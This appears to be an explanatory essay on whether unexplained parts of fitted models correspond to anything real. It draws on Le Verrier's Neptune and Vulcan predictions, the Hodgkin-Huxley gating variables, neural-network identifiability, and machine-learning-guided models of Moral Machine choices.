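# Are the unexplained parts of a fitted model real? Testing opaque components against evidence

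## When a part of a model fits but no one can explain it

A fitted model is a set of equations, a set of rules or a network with adjustable values that someone has chosen to match data. Such models often contain a part that is there only because it improves the match, such as an exponent that works better than nearby values, an extra rule, or a unit in a neural network with no obvious job. The part may correspond to something real that nobody has identified yet, or it may come from quirks of the data or the modeller's choices. The same problem arose in the nineteenth century, when the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier twice added an unseen planet to a model of the solar system to repair a misfit. Astronomers found the first planet, Neptune, but the second, Vulcan, turned out not to exist.

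### Neptune and Vulcan

William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781. By the 1820s astronomers could not explain its path using Newton's law of gravity and the pull of the known planets. They could change the law or assume there was additional matter, and the German astronomer Friedrich Wilhelm Bessel first tried changing the law. *That star is not on the map* (Krajnović, 2021) describes an unpublished manuscript of 1823 in which Bessel supposed that a planet attracts different bodies with different strengths. Saturn could then have one effective mass for the Sun and another for Uranus, which Bessel calculated as 1/2482 and 1/2428 of the Sun's mass. He gave the idea up because the value for Uranus disagreed with the mass needed to explain Saturn's effect on Jupiter.

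According to *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune* (Laskar, 2017), Le Verrier would consider changing the law of gravity only as a last resort. He reworked old sightings of Uranus, the earliest from 1690, and added 262 modern ones. He ruled out a resisting medium in space, a large moon and a comet, which left a body that pulled on Uranus slowly and continuously. On 31 August 1846 he presented its mass and orbit. Johann Galle and Heinrich d'Arrest searched from Berlin on 23 September and found a planet that night. Its longitude was 327°24′, less than two full-Moon widths from the 326°32′ Le Verrier had predicted.

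The rest of the prediction was much worse. Le Verrier put the planet's average distance from the Sun at 36 astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun) and its mass at 36 Earths. *The Planet Nine Hypothesis* (Batygin, Adams and colleagues, 2019) gives the true values as about 30 units and 17 Earths. The true distance is also outside the limits Le Verrier had stated, 35.04 to 37.90 units. By 1848 the physicist Jacques Babinet was telling the French Academy of Sciences that nobody still believed Neptune was the planet Le Verrier had calculated. Le Verrier replied that he had placed Neptune a little too far away and made it a little too big, so the two errors offset each other in the pull on Uranus. He was partly right. His estimate of the mass was about 2.1 times the true value, while mass divided by distance squared, which Batygin and colleagues single out as mattering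 most to Uranus, was about 1.5 times the true value. The observations of Uranus had fixed Neptune's direction well and the strength of its pull roughly, but had done much less to fix its mass and distance separately.

Le Verrier next studied Mercury. The point of its orbit closest to the Sun, the perihelion, moves slowly around the Sun, and he calculated that the other planets should move it by 526.7 arcseconds per century (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). Twenty-one timed passages of Mercury across the Sun's face, from 1697 to 1848, did not fit his theory. In 1859 he reported that adding 38 arcseconds per century made all of them fit to within a second, and most to within half a second. Making Venus a tenth heavier would have produced the same extra motion, but the theory would then no longer have matched the slow change in the Earth's tilt. So he proposed a planet inside Mercury's orbit,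 or a swarm of smaller bodies. That December a country doctor, Edmond Lescarbault, wrote to him about a dark object that had crossed the Sun in March. Le Verrier travelled to question him, was satisfied with his answers, and kept looking for the proposed planet, called Vulcan, for years.

Nobody found Vulcan. Astronomers were still looking for it on eclipse expeditions in 1901, 1905 and 1908 (*The 1919 measurement of the deflection of light*, 2014), and images from NASA's two STEREO spacecraft have since shown no body wider than about 6 kilometres in the region where one could survive. Pogossian (2022), in *Vulcan and anomalous displacement of Mercury's perihelion*, calculated that Vulcan as Le Verrier described it did not fit the observations either. Le Verrier had given it 1/17 of Mercury's mass. In the most favourable stable orbit, a planet of that mass raises the calculated advance of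 Mercury's perihelion from 532.0 to 533.6 arcseconds per century, but the observed figure is 575.3. Closing the gap would take a planet with about 1.6 times Mercury's mass, which astronomers would see about as easily as they see Mercury.

*Empirical Foundations of Relativistic Gravity* reports that by 1882 the American astronomer Simon Newcomb had refined the estimate of Mercury's unexplained motion to 42.95 arcseconds per century. On 18 November 1915 Albert Einstein told the Prussian Academy of Sciences that his new theory of gravity, general relativity, gives 43 arcseconds. He was not predicting an unknown fact, since *The Einstein-Besso Manuscript* says he had hoped for such a result since 1907. But he had very little room to adjust the theory to fit. The formula in his *Foundation of General Relativity* uses the speed of light and the size, shape and period of Mercury's orbit, all of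 which astronomers had already measured, whereas supporters of Vulcan could adjust its mass and distance. A 1913 draft of Einstein's theory had given only 18 arcseconds.

Adding a planet was the right repair for Uranus but the wrong one for Mercury, where the law of gravity had to change instead. No one could tell in advance, from the kind of repair alone, which would turn out right.

After the discovery of Neptune, small discrepancies seemed to remain in the orbits of the giant planets. The American astronomer Percival Lowell searched for a "Planet X" of about seven Earth masses to account for them, and in 1930 Clyde Tombaugh found Pluto close to the expected place. But Pluto has about 0.002 of the Earth's mass, some 3,200 times less than Lowell's estimate. The discrepancies disappeared after Voyager 2 flew past Neptune and astronomers corrected the planet's mass by half a percent, so Pluto's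 position near the predicted spot was a coincidence.

These planets were all components of a model. A component is any separable piece, such as a variable, an exponent, a principle or a unit. An opaque component helps a model to fit or to work, but has no accepted explanation of what it stands for or does. Le Verrier's figure of 38 arcseconds was one for more than fifty years. The target system is whatever the component should correspond to if it is real. Here that is the solar system, but in other cases it may be a nerve membrane or a mind. A mechanism consists of parts of the target system whose organised activity causes the behaviour being studied, as when Neptune's pull disturbs Uranus. An artefact is a component that comes from the data set, the modeller's choices or the tool of analysis and has no counterpart in the target system. Planet X was an artefact of a wrong mass for Neptune.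 Vulcan was an artefact of the decision to keep Newton's law, although the extra motion it was meant to explain was real.

### Summaries of data and claims about things

Saying that a planet exists is a much larger claim than saying that there is extra motion, but it is easy to move from one to the other without noticing. Psychologists in the 1940s had the same trouble with terms such as "drive" and "habit strength", which they placed between what an experimenter does to an animal and how the animal responds. In *On a Distinction Between Hypothetical Constructs and Intervening Variables*, MacCorquodale and Meehl (1948) argued that their colleagues were using the same terms for two kinds of thing.

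An intervening variable, in their usage, is a summary of measurements. Their example from physics is electrical resistance. To state a wire's resistance is to state how much current a given voltage will drive through it, so if the measurements are right, the statement about resistance is right too. A hypothetical construct asserts that some unobserved thing or process exists, as talk of electrons does. That assertion can be false even if all the measurements are right. A physicist who assumes that gases are made of small colliding particles can derive the law that pressure times volume stays constant at a fixed temperature. But no one can derive the existence of particles from the law, because particles don't appear in it.

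Their main case was an equation by the American learning theorist Clark Hull. It gives habit strength H as a product:

H = M(1 − e^(−kw)) · e^(−jt) · e^(−ut′) · (1 − e^(−iN))

Here w is the amount of reward, t the delay before it, t′ the mismatch in time between stimulus and response, and N the number of rewarded trials. The other letters are constants. A psychologist could name each of the four factors separately, or multiply some together and name the product. Four factors can be grouped in 15 ways, so, as MacCorquodale and Meehl point out, the same equation supports 15 equivalent sets of intervening variables. All 15 sets make the same predictions, so convenience is the only reason to choose one over another.

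That changes once someone says that habit strength is also a state of the animal's nervous system. The term now carries what the two psychologists, borrowing from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, call "surplus meaning", and the claim could be wrong even if the equation predicts every response correctly. They accepted such claims, since a rule against unobservable things would also exclude much of physics, but they objected to people making them without saying so. For example, a psychoanalytic text may introduce libido as a general name for basic strivings, then some pages later describe it as flowing, meeting a dam and turning into anxiety, and use those properties to explain symptoms. The nervous system has no pipes for libido to flow through, and although the psychologists allowed that some neural process might prove to have the same formal pattern, they thought it unlikely. They advised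 that a hypothetical construct should at least be compatible with what is already known in the neighbouring, more basic science.

Reification means treating an abstraction as if it were a concrete thing. The philosopher Alfred North Whitehead called this the fallacy of misplaced concreteness, but it is a fallacy only when evidence for the thing is missing. Le Verrier used much the same reasoning to infer one planet from errors in the predicted motion of Uranus and another from errors in that of Mercury. Astronomers found the first, Neptune, but the second, Vulcan, does not exist.

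### When the data leave a component open

Hull's equation has 15 readings because the data constrain only the whole product, and the psychologist chooses how to divide it into parts. A component is identifiable if the data determine its value uniquely, and often, as here, they do not. Suppose a model's output is a × b × x, where x is the input and a and b are adjustable, and the best fit requires ab = 6. Then a = 2 and b = 3 fit the data, and a = 1 and b = 6 fit equally well. More data of the same kind, however precise, cannot distinguish between these pairs. That requires an experiment that measures a alone or one in which a and b are combined differently.

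Vulcan had this defect. An equation in Batygin and colleagues shows that the motion it would add to Mercury's perihelion depends, to a first approximation, on its mass times the square of its distance from the Sun. A planet at half the distance with four times the mass would add about the same motion.

Le Verrier had met this difficulty in 1844, while studying a comet that astronomers had observed for only four months in 1770. He realized that many different orbits fitted those observations equally well, including some in which the comet might later have struck Jupiter. He wrote down the whole family of acceptable orbits as a function of a single unknown number, rather than picking the best fit. Laskar reports that he could then show this comet was not the same as either of two more recent ones, because no orbit in the family led to them. A conclusion is safe if it holds for every version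 of a model that fits the data, even when the individual components are uncertain.

Neural networks have the same ambiguity on a larger scale. A network passes numbers through layers of simple computing elements called units or neurons. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights and adds up the results. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers. Suppose a small network with two hidden units has to add two numbers. In one version, unit A carries the first number and unit B the second, and the output is A + B. In another version, A carries the sum of the two numbers and B their difference, and the output is A alone, with a weight of zero on B. Given 3 and 4, the hidden units carry 3 and 4 in the first version and 7 and −1 in the second. Both networks output 7, and they agree on every other pair of numbers too, even though unit A does something different in each.

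The general form is short. Let W1 be the table of weights (a matrix) leading into the hidden layer and W2 the table leading out of it, so that the network as a whole multiplies its input by W2W1. Choose any matrix R that has an inverse R⁻¹, meaning any mixing of the hidden units that can be undone. Then

W2W1 = (W2R)(R⁻¹W1)

because R and R⁻¹ cancel. The right-hand side is a network with different hidden units and exactly the same outputs. There are infinitely many choices of R, so in a purely linear layer the behaviour of the network gives no reason to prefer one set of units over another.

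Most networks are not purely linear. They apply some nonlinear function to each hidden unit separately, and this removes most of the freedom. A common choice replaces every negative number with zero. With that step added, give the two networks the inputs 3 and −4. In the first, the hidden values 3 and −4 become 3 and 0, and the output is 3. In the second, −1 and 7 become 0 and 7, and since the output copies A, it is 0. The two versions are no longer the same network. With this particular function, the only remixings that are safe whatever the other weights happen to be are changes in the order of the units and changes of scale, in which a unit's incoming weights grow by some positive factor and its outgoing weights shrink by the same factor. (The second is the ab = 6 ambiguity again.)

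This makes individual units a more sensible place to look for meaning than they would be in a linear layer. It does not guarantee that each unit has one meaning, or that a second network trained on the same data will learn the same units. Wherever a network passes numbers along without a nonlinear step, those numbers can again be remixed freely.

### Two questions about a part of a network

A component of a trained network can be checked against two things, rather than one as with a planet, and people who ask whether a unit is "real" may have either in mind. They may want to know whether the unit matches something in the world, or the mind, that the network models. Or they may want to know whether their own description of the unit matches what the network computes, in which case the network is the target system.

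The answers can differ. Imagine a network trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, with a unit that responds to a small label that one hospital prints on its films. Patients at that hospital are sicker than average, so the unit improves the predictions. "This unit detects the hospital's label" is then a true account of the network's computation, even though the label doesn't correspond to anything in the patients' lungs. Now imagine that a researcher describes another unit as a detector of fluid in the lungs, but it actually responds to the overall brightness of the film. That description is false, even though fluid is a real sign of pneumonia. Evidence about lungs can't correct the mistake, because it doesn't show what the unit responds to. Probing the network, in turn, can't show that hospital labels have nothing to do with disease.

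For most components, of either kind, there is no telescope to point. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) faced this with psychological tests. Their rule was that researchers must investigate what a test really measures whenever no accepted standard fully defines the quality in question. In practice the evidence about an opaque component comes from a handful of kinds of test, which differ a good deal in how much they can prove:

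- Direct observation means looking for the counterpart itself, as Galle and d'Arrest did.
- A new prediction is a consequence of the component that played no role in building the model, such as the bending of starlight by the Sun, which general relativity implied and astronomers measured in 1919.
- An intervention changes or removes the component, or its supposed counterpart, to see whether the predicted effect follows.
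- Refitting means fitting the model again, on other data or from another starting point, to see whether the same component comes back.
- A control model, also called a null model, is a system that certainly lacks the claimed structure, such as an untrained network, and on which the same analysis should find nothing.

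## The gating variables in the Hodgkin-Huxley model of the nerve impulse

A nerve impulse is a brief reversal of the voltage across the outer membrane of a nerve fibre, and it travels along the fibre. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley (1952), in *A Quantitative Description of Membrane Current and Its Application to Conduction*, described it with equations that contain a fourth power and a third power. They chose these exponents because the resulting curves fitted their measurements. They also suggested a physical picture in which charged particles inside the membrane have to move into position before ions can cross. Biologists have since found the proteins that let the ions through, so we can compare the imagined particles with what the membrane contains.

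### Holding the voltage still

A nerve fibre contains much more potassium than the fluid around it, and much less sodium. Both are present as positively charged atoms, or ions. At rest the inside of the fibre is electrically negative. During an impulse, sodium ions flow in and make the inside positive, then potassium ions flow out and make it negative again. These flows are hard to study in a working nerve because the voltage controls how easily ions cross the fibre's membrane, and the ions change the voltage as they cross.

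The voltage clamp breaks this circle. An amplifier holds the membrane at a voltage the experimenter chooses, and the current it supplies shows how much charge the ions are carrying. Hodgkin and Huxley used the giant axon of the squid, a nerve fibre about half a millimetre wide, which has room for a wire electrode down the middle. *The crucial decade that ion channels were proven to exist* (Catacuzzeno, Michelucci and Franciolini, 2025) recounts how they separated the sodium and potassium currents. They replaced the sodium outside the fibre with choline, an ion that cannot cross the membrane. Potassium carried the remaining current, and subtracting it from the original total gave the sodium current.

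They then turned currents into conductances. A conductance measures how easily an ion crosses, and equals the current divided by the voltage driving it. For potassium the driving voltage is V − E_K, where V is the membrane voltage and E_K is the voltage at which potassium has no net tendency to flow either way. In the modern sign convention, which Brown adopts in *A companion guide to the Hodgkin-Huxley papers*, the two currents are

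I_K = g_K · n⁴ · (V − E_K)

I_Na = g_Na · m³h · (V − E_Na)

Here g_K and g_Na are the largest conductances the membrane can reach. The gating variables n, m and h are numbers between 0 and 1 that determine how much of the maximum is available at a given moment. When the inside of the fibre becomes less negative, a change that physiologists call depolarization, n and m rise and h falls. The fall in h shuts off the sodium current within a few milliseconds even if the voltage stays up, which is called inactivation. All three variables obey the same kind of rule. For n it is

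dn/dt = α(1 − n) − βn

where the rates α and β depend only on the voltage. At a fixed voltage, n approaches a steady value along an exponential curve with time constant τ = 1/(α + β).

### Why a power, and why the fourth

After a depolarization, the potassium conductance rises with a marked delay, but it starts to fall as soon as the voltage returns to its earlier level. A plain exponential can describe the fall but not the delay. Raising n to a power, here the fourth, gives both. Suppose n starts at 0 and approaches 1, so that n = 1 − e^(−t/τ). When t = τ, n has reached 0.63 but n⁴ is only about 0.16. When n falls from 1 towards 0, n = e^(−t/τ), so n⁴ = e^(−4t/τ), a plain exponential that falls four times as fast.

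| Time since the voltage step | n, rising | n⁴, rising | n⁴, falling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25τ | 0.22 | 0.002 | 0.37 |
| 0.5τ | 0.39 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| τ | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| 2τ | 0.86 | 0.56 | under 0.001 |

The particles give this arithmetic a physical meaning. If potassium can cross at some spot only when four independent particles are all in position, and each is in position a fraction n of the time, then the spot is open a fraction n⁴ of the time. It opens only after all four have arrived, which causes the delay, but it closes as soon as any one of them leaves. For sodium, Hodgkin and Huxley supposed that three such particles open the spot and that a particle of another kind can block it, which gives m³h.

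The measured conductance started to rise later than n⁴ does. Hodgkin and Huxley wrote that a fifth or sixth power might have fit better, but that the improvement was not worth the extra complication. They were solving the equations numerically in small steps, and they left some of the calculations unfinished because they took too much work.

The data could not determine the exponent precisely, because τ was adjustable too. If n⁶ replaces n⁴ and τ is 17 per cent shorter, the two rising curves differ by at most about 4 per cent of their full height. This is a milder version of the ab = 6 problem, since precise enough measurements can distinguish the two curves. Kenneth Cole and John Moore published the first independent confirmation of the equations in 1960, and according to *Enhancing the Hodgkin-Huxley Equations* (2015), the sixth power fitted their potassium currents best.

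Hodgkin and Huxley also chose the form of h for convenience. They saw two possible explanations for why the sodium conductance rises and then falls. The activating particles might change chemically after they had moved, which a single variable with a more complicated equation could describe. Or a separate, slower particle might move in and block the ions, which would require two variables with simple equations. They chose the two-variable form because it was easier to apply to the results.

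### A successful prediction and a warning

Hodgkin and Huxley took all their constants from voltage-clamp records, then calculated what the membrane would do with the clamp off. To find the speed of an impulse, they tried different values until the calculated voltage returned to its resting value instead of running off towards plus or minus infinity. The speed that worked was 18.8 metres per second, against 21.2 measured in the same fibre. The equations also gave roughly the right shape of impulse, a threshold of about 6 millivolts, against 8 in the experiment, and the period just after an impulse in which the nerve cannot fire again.

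The calculated impulse had too sharp a peak, which Hodgkin and Huxley attributed to the insufficient delay in n⁴. The calculated exchange of potassium across the membrane was also too large, and they had no satisfactory explanation for this.

The agreement is better evidence than a good fit because the fitting used none of these results. Even so, Hodgkin and Huxley warned that "the success of the equations is no evidence in favour of the mechanism" they had tentatively had in mind. They thought equations of a very different form could have described the clamp data equally well and would probably have predicted the impulse equally well. The impulse depends on how the conductances change over time, so any equations that reproduce those changes would also predict the impulse, whatever particles they are taken to describe.

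Hodgkin and Huxley had already had to abandon one mechanism that fitted some of their data. They first supposed that sodium crosses the membrane attached to a negatively charged carrier molecule, which agreed reasonably well with the sodium current 0.2 milliseconds after a depolarization. But the carriers would have to move inwards before they could release any sodium, and because they were negatively charged, this movement would produce a large outward current, which the experiments did not show.

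### The missing current

Hodgkin and Huxley were more confident that something in the membrane carried a charge. The sodium conductance grew by a factor of e, about 2.7, for every 4 millivolts of depolarization. If a single elementary charge (the charge of one proton) had to cross the membrane, the same increase would take about 25 millivolts, so the gate seemed to involve about six charges. The potassium conductance was a little less steep and implied about 4.5. The steepness did not show how the charge was divided, such as whether one particle carried six charges or six particles carried one each. But they found it hard to avoid concluding that some component of the membrane moved and behaved as if it had a large charge.

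A moving charge is an electric current, so the charged gates should produce a small current of their own as they open. Hodgkin and Huxley looked for this current at the voltage where sodium has no net flow, and found nothing. They concluded that it could hardly exceed a few per cent of the largest sodium current. To explain why it was so small, they supposed that the active sites were sparse and that each let many ions through, an assumption that needed a separate test.

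It took two decades for the test to work. *Fifty years of gating currents and channel gating* (Catacuzzeno, Conti and Franciolini, 2023) describes how Clay Armstrong and Francisco Bezanilla failed in 1971, then succeeded with a better method and published the result in 1973. They replaced the sodium with ions that cannot cross the membrane and blocked the sodium channels with tetrodotoxin, a fish poison. This left the current that charges the membrane, as it would an ordinary capacitor, whenever the voltage changes. That current was much larger than the one they were looking for. Equal voltage steps up and down produce equal and opposite charging currents, so they alternated the two to cancel these currents out. The brief current that remained was about 2 per cent of the maximum sodium current and was nearly over before the sodium current would have begun. Martin Schneider and Knox Chandler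 had reported a similar movement of charge in frog muscle a few months earlier.

Physiologists call this the gating current. It was strong evidence for a moving charge, but it did not confirm the number of particles, because any gate that voltage operates must contain charges that the voltage can push, however many moving parts it has.

### Four domains and a charged segment

In 1984 biologists cloned the sodium channel of the electric eel. An ion channel is a protein with a pore through which ions cross the membrane, an idea that Hodgkin and Huxley never mentioned in their 1952 papers. The eel channel is a chain of about 1,800 amino acids that folds into four similar domains, each of which crosses the membrane six times. The fourth crossing in each domain, the S4 segment, has four to seven positively charged amino acids, each separated from the next by two uncharged ones. Soon afterwards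 other teams cloned Shaker, a potassium channel from the fruit fly. It consists of four separate subunits, each built like one domain of the sodium channel, with the same kind of S4 segment.

If S4 senses the voltage, removing its charges should make the channel less sensitive to voltage. Walter Stühmer, Franco Conti and their co-workers replaced charged amino acids in the first domain of the sodium channel with neutral or negative ones, and the sensitivity fell. The result was not conclusive, because several of the altered channels were hard to produce and others opened and closed abnormally.

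Shaker, about a quarter of the size, was easier to work with. *The 70‐year search for the voltage‐sensing mechanism of ion channels* (Catacuzzeno and Franciolini, 2022) describes how two groups measured the charge that moves in each channel by dividing the total gating charge by the number of channels. Sanjay Aggarwal and Roderick MacKinnon counted the channels with a radioactive toxin that binds to them, and found 13.6 elementary charges per channel. They found that neutralizing any one of the first four charges on S4 lowered this total by about four, as expected from losing one charge in each of four subunits. Bezanilla's group found reductions of five to seven, which is more than the lost charges can account for, so their mutations must also have disturbed the channel in some other way.

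Most later estimates of the total charge are between 12 and 14. The 1952 figures of 4.5 and 6 were minimum values, because the calculation assumes that the charge crosses in a single step. If it crosses in several, the conductance rises less steeply than it would if the same charge crossed in one.

Hodgkin and Huxley had pictured negative particles moving inwards, whereas S4 has positive charges and moves outwards. Both movements produce the same current, so the voltage clamp could not distinguish them. Researchers distinguished them by chemical labelling. They placed cysteine, a reactive amino acid, at chosen positions on S4 and tested whether a chemical could reach it. At several positions, the chemical reached the cysteine from inside the cell when the inside was strongly negative, and from outside after a depolarization.

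### Where the particles went wrong

The independent particles wrongly implied that the gating current would decay three times more slowly than the sodium current when the voltage goes back. Three particles then leave their positions, each at the same rate. The first departure closes the gate, so the sodium current should fall three times as fast as any one particle moves. The gating current comes from all the particles, so it should last until the slow ones have moved too. Catacuzzeno and colleagues report in their review of gating currents that, in the squid axon, the gating current was rarely more than 1.2 times slower than the sodium current.

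A model in which the parts depend on one another can reproduce the measured ratio. With independent particles, a gate that has all three in position loses the first particle at a rate of 3β, the second at 2β and the last at β. Later modellers instead gave the channel a chain of closed states with the same backward rate at each step, which brings the ratio down to about 1.2.

The particles also have more than two positions. If each particle could only be in place or out of place, the gating current would be largest at the start. At strong depolarizations, however, Armstrong and Bezanilla saw it take tens of microseconds to peak. Years later Bezanilla and his colleagues concluded that this slow rise was an artefact of electrical resistance in the narrow space around the squid axon, because it almost vanished when they charged the membrane evenly. But other groups still found it after correcting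 for the resistance, and it also appeared clearly in Shaker channels. In a model that Richard Aldrich and co-workers built from the Shaker data, each S4 segment makes two movements, mostly independently of the other segments, and the four then cooperate in a final step that opens the pore.

The model was wrong about the blocking particle in a different way. After a depolarization of less than a millisecond, about as much charge moves back as moved out, but after one of more than ten milliseconds, only about a third returns. This shortfall develops at the same rate as inactivation, and pronase, an enzyme that cuts up proteins, greatly reduces both. Armstrong and Bezanilla concluded that inactivation follows from activation, and that it depends on voltage only because activation does. They proposed that part of the channel protein hangs loose inside the cell like a ball on a chain and plugs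 the pore after it opens.

The sodium channel has a blocking part, as in the version Hodgkin and Huxley chose, but its timing depends on the activating parts, as in the version they did not choose. The variable h describes well when the sodium current shuts off, but it does not correspond to a separate particle driven by the voltage.

### Four particles, four subunits

Catacuzzeno and Franciolini call the exponents a remarkable prediction that has held up over time. The potassium channel has four subunits, and the exponent of n is four. The sodium channel has four domains and the exponent of m is three, but they see a match here too, because the first three domains are mainly responsible for opening the channel. In one experiment, researchers attached fluorescent labels to the S4 segments of a sodium channel and tracked their movement by changes in the light. The segments in the first three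 domains moved quickly while the fourth lagged, and the sodium current began before the fourth had visibly moved.

This supports treating the fourth domain separately, but the comparison is flexible, because a sodium exponent of four would also have matched the four domains directly. For potassium, four was one of only a few plausible exponents, so choosing it was not very impressive. Hodgkin and Huxley needed at least a third- or fourth-order equation to describe the delay, and thought a fifth or sixth power might do better. They chose four partly to save work.

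Other preparations give other exponents. *Power spectral analysis of voltage-gated channels in neurons* notes that the equations Bernhard Frankenhaeuser and Huxley later wrote for myelinated nerve, whose fibres have an insulating sheath, use n² for potassium. It also describes a three-state model that has no exponent but comes close to n⁴ if its four rates are free to vary. *Voltage-Gated Sodium Channels in Neocortical Pyramidal Neurons Display Cole-Moore Activation Kinetics* reports that in sodium channels from the rat's cortex, the delay before opening depends strongly on the starting voltage. By a rough estimate, a step from the cells' resting voltage would require about four gates instead of three.

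The exponent describes the delay, which depends on more than the number of sensors. Four sensors that each move twice take eight steps before the final opening, and the pore may add more. *Mechanism underlying delayed rectifying in human voltage-mediated activation Eag2 channel* presents four structures of a human potassium channel in non-conducting states. Changing either of two sites in the pore altered the delay without obviously changing voltage sensitivity, and the researchers propose that the delay comes from passing through several non-conducting states.

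The match between n = 4 and four subunits therefore looks partly lucky. The slow start of the current supported the insight that several similar parts must all move before ions can cross. The exact number had much weaker support, since a sixth power fit better and would have suggested six subunits in a channel that has four.

### Did the equations explain the impulse?

Philosophers of science disagree about what the model had achieved in 1952, when nobody knew about any of these proteins. On one traditional view, explaining an event means deriving it from laws of nature and initial conditions. Craver (2008), in *Physical law and mechanistic explanation in the Hodgkin and Huxley model*, observes that the model seems an ideal example of this, yet Hodgkin and Huxley insisted that it was not an explanation. Craver agrees with them, arguing that explanations describe mechanisms. On this view,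 a model that leaves out how the membrane changes its permeability is at best a sketch of an explanation, however well it predicts. *Thinking About the Nerve Impulse* likewise treats the conductance equations as only an empirical description.

Levy, in *What was Hodgkin and Huxley's Achievement?*, replies that the model leaves out molecular detail on purpose. An impulse is the joint effect of many small events in the membrane, and the equations explain the behaviour of the whole cell by adding those events together. On this view, the model is an abstraction that omits details the explanation doesn't need, rather than a sketch with gaps that someone should fill. *Potential Controversies* (2022) goes further and challenges the claim that Hodgkin and Huxley themselves denied their model explanatory power. It concludes that the model is causal and, in an important sense, explanatory.

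The 1952 text supports this last reading more than Craver's. The famous warning concerns the mechanism by which the permeability changes, but in the next paragraph Hodgkin and Huxley write that the permeability changes themselves are "a sufficient explanation" of the wide range of phenomena they had fitted. They had causal evidence for that claim, since replacing the sodium outside the fibre abolished the inward current, but they had no comparable evidence for the four particles. In MacCorquodale and Meehl's terms, n was an intervening variable, a summary of how the conductance behaves, and the particles were a hypothetical construct.

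Levy's defence leaves the evidence for the gating particles unchanged. If the explanation of the impulse doesn't need molecular detail, it works about as well with n⁶ as with n⁴, so its success cannot show how many parts the gate has.

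## Principles added to models of human moral and economic choice

When psychologists add a principle such as "spare the young" to a model of how people choose, they can usually test it only against people's choices. No one can isolate such a principle, whereas biologists could check Hodgkin and Huxley's particles against real proteins. Psychologists can now find candidate principles quickly by training a neural network on a very large set of choices and looking for the cases it predicts better than a simple model does. Some of these principles have held up in new experiments, but at least one partly reflects careless answers in the data set it came from.

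### A simple model of moral choice and a better predictor

The Moral Machine is an online game about a self-driving car that can't avoid killing someone. Players choose who dies by deciding whether the car stays in its lane or swerves. The twenty kinds of character include a girl, an old woman, a doctor, a criminal and a dog. They may be crossing legally, illegally, or where there is no signal. Players in over two hundred countries made about 40 million decisions. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) uses the 15.2 million in which an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians.

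Their simple model gives each side of the road a value v:

v = Σ uᵢlᵢ + Σ λₘfₘ

Here lᵢ is the number of characters of type i on that side, and uᵢ is the weight of that type. Each fₘ is 1 if some moral principle applies to the side and 0 if it doesn't, and λₘ is the strength of the principle. The model started with two principles, a penalty for a side that the car must swerve to save and a penalty for a side that is crossing illegally. The probability that a player saves the left side is

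P(left) = e^(v_left) / (e^(v_left) + e^(v_right))

so equal values give 50 per cent, and a lead of 1 gives 73 per cent.

The neural network received the same information about each dilemma as the simple model, but it had more than 3,000 adjustable weights instead of 22 and could combine the inputs in any way that improved its predictions. It predicted worse than the simple model when trained on few decisions, but overtook it as the data grew. On dilemmas held back from the fitting, the network was right 76.8 per cent of the time, compared with 75.6 per cent for the simple model.

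Agrawal and his colleagues looked for the dilemmas on which the network and the simple model disagreed most, worked out what those dilemmas had in common, and added it to the simple model as a new principle. Then they fitted the simple model again and repeated the search. They did not try to interpret the network's units. They call this method scientific regret minimization, where "regret" means errors that a better model could have avoided, as opposed to errors that no model could avoid because people's answers vary.

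### Why the network is a better guide than the data

The usual way to improve a model is to list its largest raw residuals, which are the differences between its predictions and the data. In a large data set this list can be misleading. Suppose 20 per cent of people would make a certain choice, but only 20 people have faced the dilemma. Chance will often shift the recorded figure by about 9 percentage points, so a model that correctly predicts 20 per cent will seem wrong. As the number of dilemmas grows, the largest of these chance errors become more extreme, and they end up at the top of the list.

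Let f be the true rate for a dilemma, g the simple model's prediction, and y the recorded rate, which is f plus random noise with variance σ². On average over the dilemmas,

(y − g)² = (f − g)² + σ²

Only the first term on the right is the model's fault. If f̂ is the network's prediction, then comparing the two models gives, again on average,

(f̂ − g)² = (f − g)² + 2(f − g)(f̂ − f) + (f̂ − f)²

The last two terms come from the network's mistakes. Once they add up to less than σ², the gap between the models, which Agrawal and colleagues call the smoothed residual, follows the simple model's true errors more closely than the raw residual does. The network's mistakes shrink as it trains on more data, while σ² stays the same. No one can observe f directly, so when the network outperformed the simple model, the researchers took this as a sign that they had enough data. The middle term also shows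 that the method can't detect a mistake both models make, because that mistake leaves no gap between them.

The largest raw residual in the Moral Machine data comes from a dilemma in which a car is heading for a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, and can swerve into a dog and three cats. According to the data, 99.4 per cent of 649 players let the car kill the people. The simple model predicted 11.5 per cent and the network 16.8. Agrawal and his colleagues found 44 other dilemmas of the same kind, and in all of them between 11.3 and 25.5 per cent of players chose to kill the people. With 649 players, chance would rarely move the figure by more than 4 or 5 points, so the record for this dilemma is almost certainly wrong. Later lists of raw residuals include a dilemma in which none of 1,124 players made a choice that the network predicted 44 per cent would make. A researcher who trusted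 the raw residuals would have added principles to the model to explain faulty records.

The smoothed residuals were easier to understand. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019), an earlier version of the study, gives the example of a car heading for a pregnant woman who is crossing illegally, with a cat crossing legally on the other side. Players saved the woman 78 per cent of the time, and the network predicted 80 per cent. The simple model predicted 41 per cent, because its penalties for swerving and for illegal crossing together outweighed its preference for saving a woman over a cat. Players seemed to follow a rule that people come before animals, whatever the crossing signal. A second group of dilemmas suggested a similar rule in favour of the young. Only 35 per cent of players saved an old man crossing legally rather than a boy crossing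 illegally, while the simple model predicted 65 per cent.

### What the added principles did

The Moral Machine's designers deliberately built six contrasts into the game: humans against animals, old against young, male against female, fat against fit, high against low status, and more against fewer characters. Agrawal and his colleagues added all six to their model. In the next round they added finer contrasts, such as doctors or pregnant women against other people. They then let the contrasts interact with the crossing signal and the direction of the car.

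| Model | Accuracy on held-back dilemmas |
|---|---|
| Two principles, no character weights | 63.0% |
| Character weights, no principles | 71.9% |
| Both (the starting model) | 75.6% |
| With six contrasts added | 76.0% |
| With finer contrasts | 76.4% |
| With two-way combinations | 76.4% |
| With three-way combinations | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |

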